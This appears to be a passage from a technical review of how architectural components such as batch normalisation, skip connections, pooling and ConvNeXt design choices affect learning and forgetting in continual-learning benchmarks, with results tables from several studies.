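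Graldi and colleagues also removed the skip connections from their six-layer networks and found no significant change in how forgetting depended on width and feature learning. Skip connections therefore seem to matter mostly in deep networks, but none of these studies compared deep networks with and without them while measuring learning and forgetting separately.

### Why batch normalisation can help or hurt

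Batch normalisation improved learning on Split CIFAR-100 without increasing forgetting in the plain networks. Mirzadeh and colleagues got a very different result on five Permuted MNIST tasks with an MLP of 128 units per layer.

| Network | Learning accuracy | Average forgetting | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 95.5% | 10.9 | 86.8% |
| MLP with batch normalisation | 97.8% | 32.5 | 73.2% |

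The network with batch normalisation learned each task slightly better but forgot three times as much. In *Continual Normalization*, Pham, Liu and Hoi (2022) traced part of this forgetting to the running averages that batch normalisation uses at test time. After the network trains on a new task, these averages describe the new data, but the network applies them to old data too. Pham, Liu and Hoi call this the cross-task normalisation effect.

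For example, suppose a unit's values on task 1 have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so batch normalisation turns a value of 3 into +1. On task 2, the values have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2. After training on task 2, the same task 1 value of 3 becomes (3 − 6)/2 = −1.5, so the next layer receives a different input even if no weight has changed.

With the usual setting, each training batch moves the running average a tenth of the way towards that batch's statistics, so only 1% of the task 1 value remains after 44 batches of task 2.

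This explains why the benchmark matters. The photographs in Split CIFAR-100 have similar colours and textures in every task, so the statistics stay about the same. Each new task in Permuted MNIST shuffles the pixels differently, so each first-layer weight receives different pixels and the statistics of every unit in that layer change. Mirzadeh and colleagues plotted the first-layer statistics and found that they barely changed on Split CIFAR-100 but changed more on Permuted MNIST. They did not plot deeper layers, whose inputs also depend on weights that change during training.

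Pham and colleagues measured the effect directly in a small MLP with batch normalisation, trained on five Permuted MNIST tasks of 2,000 training images each. They then replaced the batch normalisation running averages with statistics from the training data of all five tasks, without changing the weights. Average forgetting fell from 18.7 to 15.1 points, while learning accuracy hardly changed.

Outdated statistics therefore accounted for about a fifth of the forgetting in this network. The true share could be larger, because statistics pooled over five tasks do not fit any one task exactly. Batch normalisation also changes how the weights move in training, and replacing the averages afterwards cannot undo that.

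Batch normalisation did increase forgetting on Split CIFAR-100 in a second experiment by Pham and colleagues. Their networks saw each new image only once and replayed some old ones. They compared batch normalisation with group normalisation, which needs no running averages because it uses the mean and variance of groups of channels within a single image. They also tested their own method, continual normalisation, which applies group normalisation and then batch normalisation.

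| Normalisation | Learning accuracy | Average forgetting | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3% | 4.5 | 55.9% |
| Batch | 71.6% | 9.2 | 65.0% |
| Group | 68.0% | 7.4 | 63.4% |
| Continual | 74.3% | 7.3 | 67.5% |

Batch normalisation doubled forgetting, but the network learned far more and still finished 9 points ahead of the one without normalisation. Better learning does not explain all the extra forgetting, since the network lost 13% of its learning accuracy, compared with 8% without normalisation. Group normalisation reduced forgetting but also somewhat reduced learning. With continual normalisation, the network forgot as little as with group normalisation and learned better than with either batch or group normalisation alone.

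Replaying old examples probably reduces the harm from batch normalisation, because the stored images keep old data in the running averages. In the Permuted MNIST experiment, replacing the averages lowered forgetting by 3.5 points without replay but only 0.8 points with it.

### Changing several parts at once

The improvements from separate components add up only partly. Adding max pooling, batch normalisation and skip connections to a plain CNN x4 raised its average accuracy by 9.6 points, to 77.7%. The same additions raised the accuracy of CNN x16, which already had a much wider classifier, by only 2.1 points. On Split ImageNet-1K, they raised CNN x6 from 66.7% to 72.1%, higher than ResNet-50 even after ResNet-50's pooling was changed.

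Mirzadeh and colleagues also compared architecture changes with methods designed to reduce forgetting. On Split CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 without global average pooling reached 67.4% average accuracy with ordinary training. The standard ResNet-18 reached 50.6% with elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes changes to important weights, and 64.3% with replay of 1,000 stored images. Combining replay with the altered ResNet-18 gave 74.4%, higher than either change alone.

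ArchCraft, a method by Lu, Feng and colleagues, automates the choice of architecture. It starts with ten random designs, alters the better ones and keeps the best, repeating this for 20 generations. It can change the width, the depth, and where the network adds channels or shrinks its feature maps. On the 20-task version of Split CIFAR-100, its design reached 82.4% final accuracy with plain training in the task-incremental setting. AlexNet, an older convolutional network with slightly more weights, reached 53.8%. Training a separate copy of ArchCraft's design for each task, which rules out forgetting, gave only slightly higher accuracy, 83.6%.

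The search ranked candidates by their test accuracy on this same benchmark, which probably inflates the winner's score. On ImageNet-100, a fairer test because the search did not use it, the new design reached 52.0% over 20 tasks, compared with 35.4% for AlexNet. It also forgot less and learned new tasks better than AlexNet on a ten-task version of Split CIFAR-100, so its gains did not come from weaker learning.

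*Grow-Prune-Freeze Networks* (2026), a study of networks for navigation by smell, partly agrees with other work. Replacing global average pooling with max pooling and adding batch normalisation worked well and seemed to help the networks stay able to learn. But deeper networks beat shallower, wider ones in nearly every run. The paper suggests that its small training sets favoured deeper networks and expects wider ones to do better with more data, but did not test this.

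### What ConvNeXt changes

ConvNeXt is a newer convolutional network that borrows design choices from vision transformers. In *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) started with ResNet-50 and changed it step by step, measuring ImageNet accuracy after each change. A modern training recipe alone raised accuracy from 76.1% to 78.8%. The design changes then raised it to 82.0%. The table compares the result, ConvNeXt-Tiny, with ResNet-50.

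| Part | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-Tiny |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | Overlapping 7 × 7 convolution, then max pooling | 4 × 4 convolution on separate patches |
| Main convolutions | 3 × 3, combining all channels | 7 × 7, one channel at a time |
| Shape of a block | Narrow in the middle | Four times as wide in the middle |
| Non-linear functions | ReLU after every convolution | One smoother function, GELU, per block |
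| Normalisation | Batch normalisation after every convolution | One layer normalisation per block |
| Shrinking the maps | Inside the blocks | Separate layers between groups of blocks |
| Input to the classifier | 2,048 numbers after global average pooling | 768 numbers after global average pooling |

Both networks have skip connections. ConvNeXt uses layer normalisation, which works on all the channels of a single image together, so it has no running averages to go out of date.

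The component studies suggest that some of these changes might reduce forgetting and others might increase it. Layer normalisation should remove the cross-task normalisation effect, which would help most when inputs change sharply. Removing max pooling might weaken learning, as it did in plain networks. ConvNeXt-Tiny also keeps global average pooling and has a narrower classifier input than ResNet-50, which could make it forget more in the task-incremental setting.

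No experiment appears to have tested these predictions. Benjamin and colleagues trained ConvNeXt-Tiny and ResNet-18 on Split CIFAR-100, but varied only momentum for both networks and width for ConvNeXt-Tiny. Their width experiment multiplied the channels in every layer, so it also widened the input to the classifier. Some of the gain they attribute to their update rule's behaviour in wide networks could therefore come from the classifier alone.

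Liu and colleagues turned a ResNet into ConvNeXt through a sequence of changes. Training each intermediate network on Split CIFAR-100 with its own tuned settings, and reporting learning accuracy beside forgetting, would show which of those changes affect retention. Repeating the last step without global average pooling would show whether ConvNeXt's narrow classifier input limits its retention.
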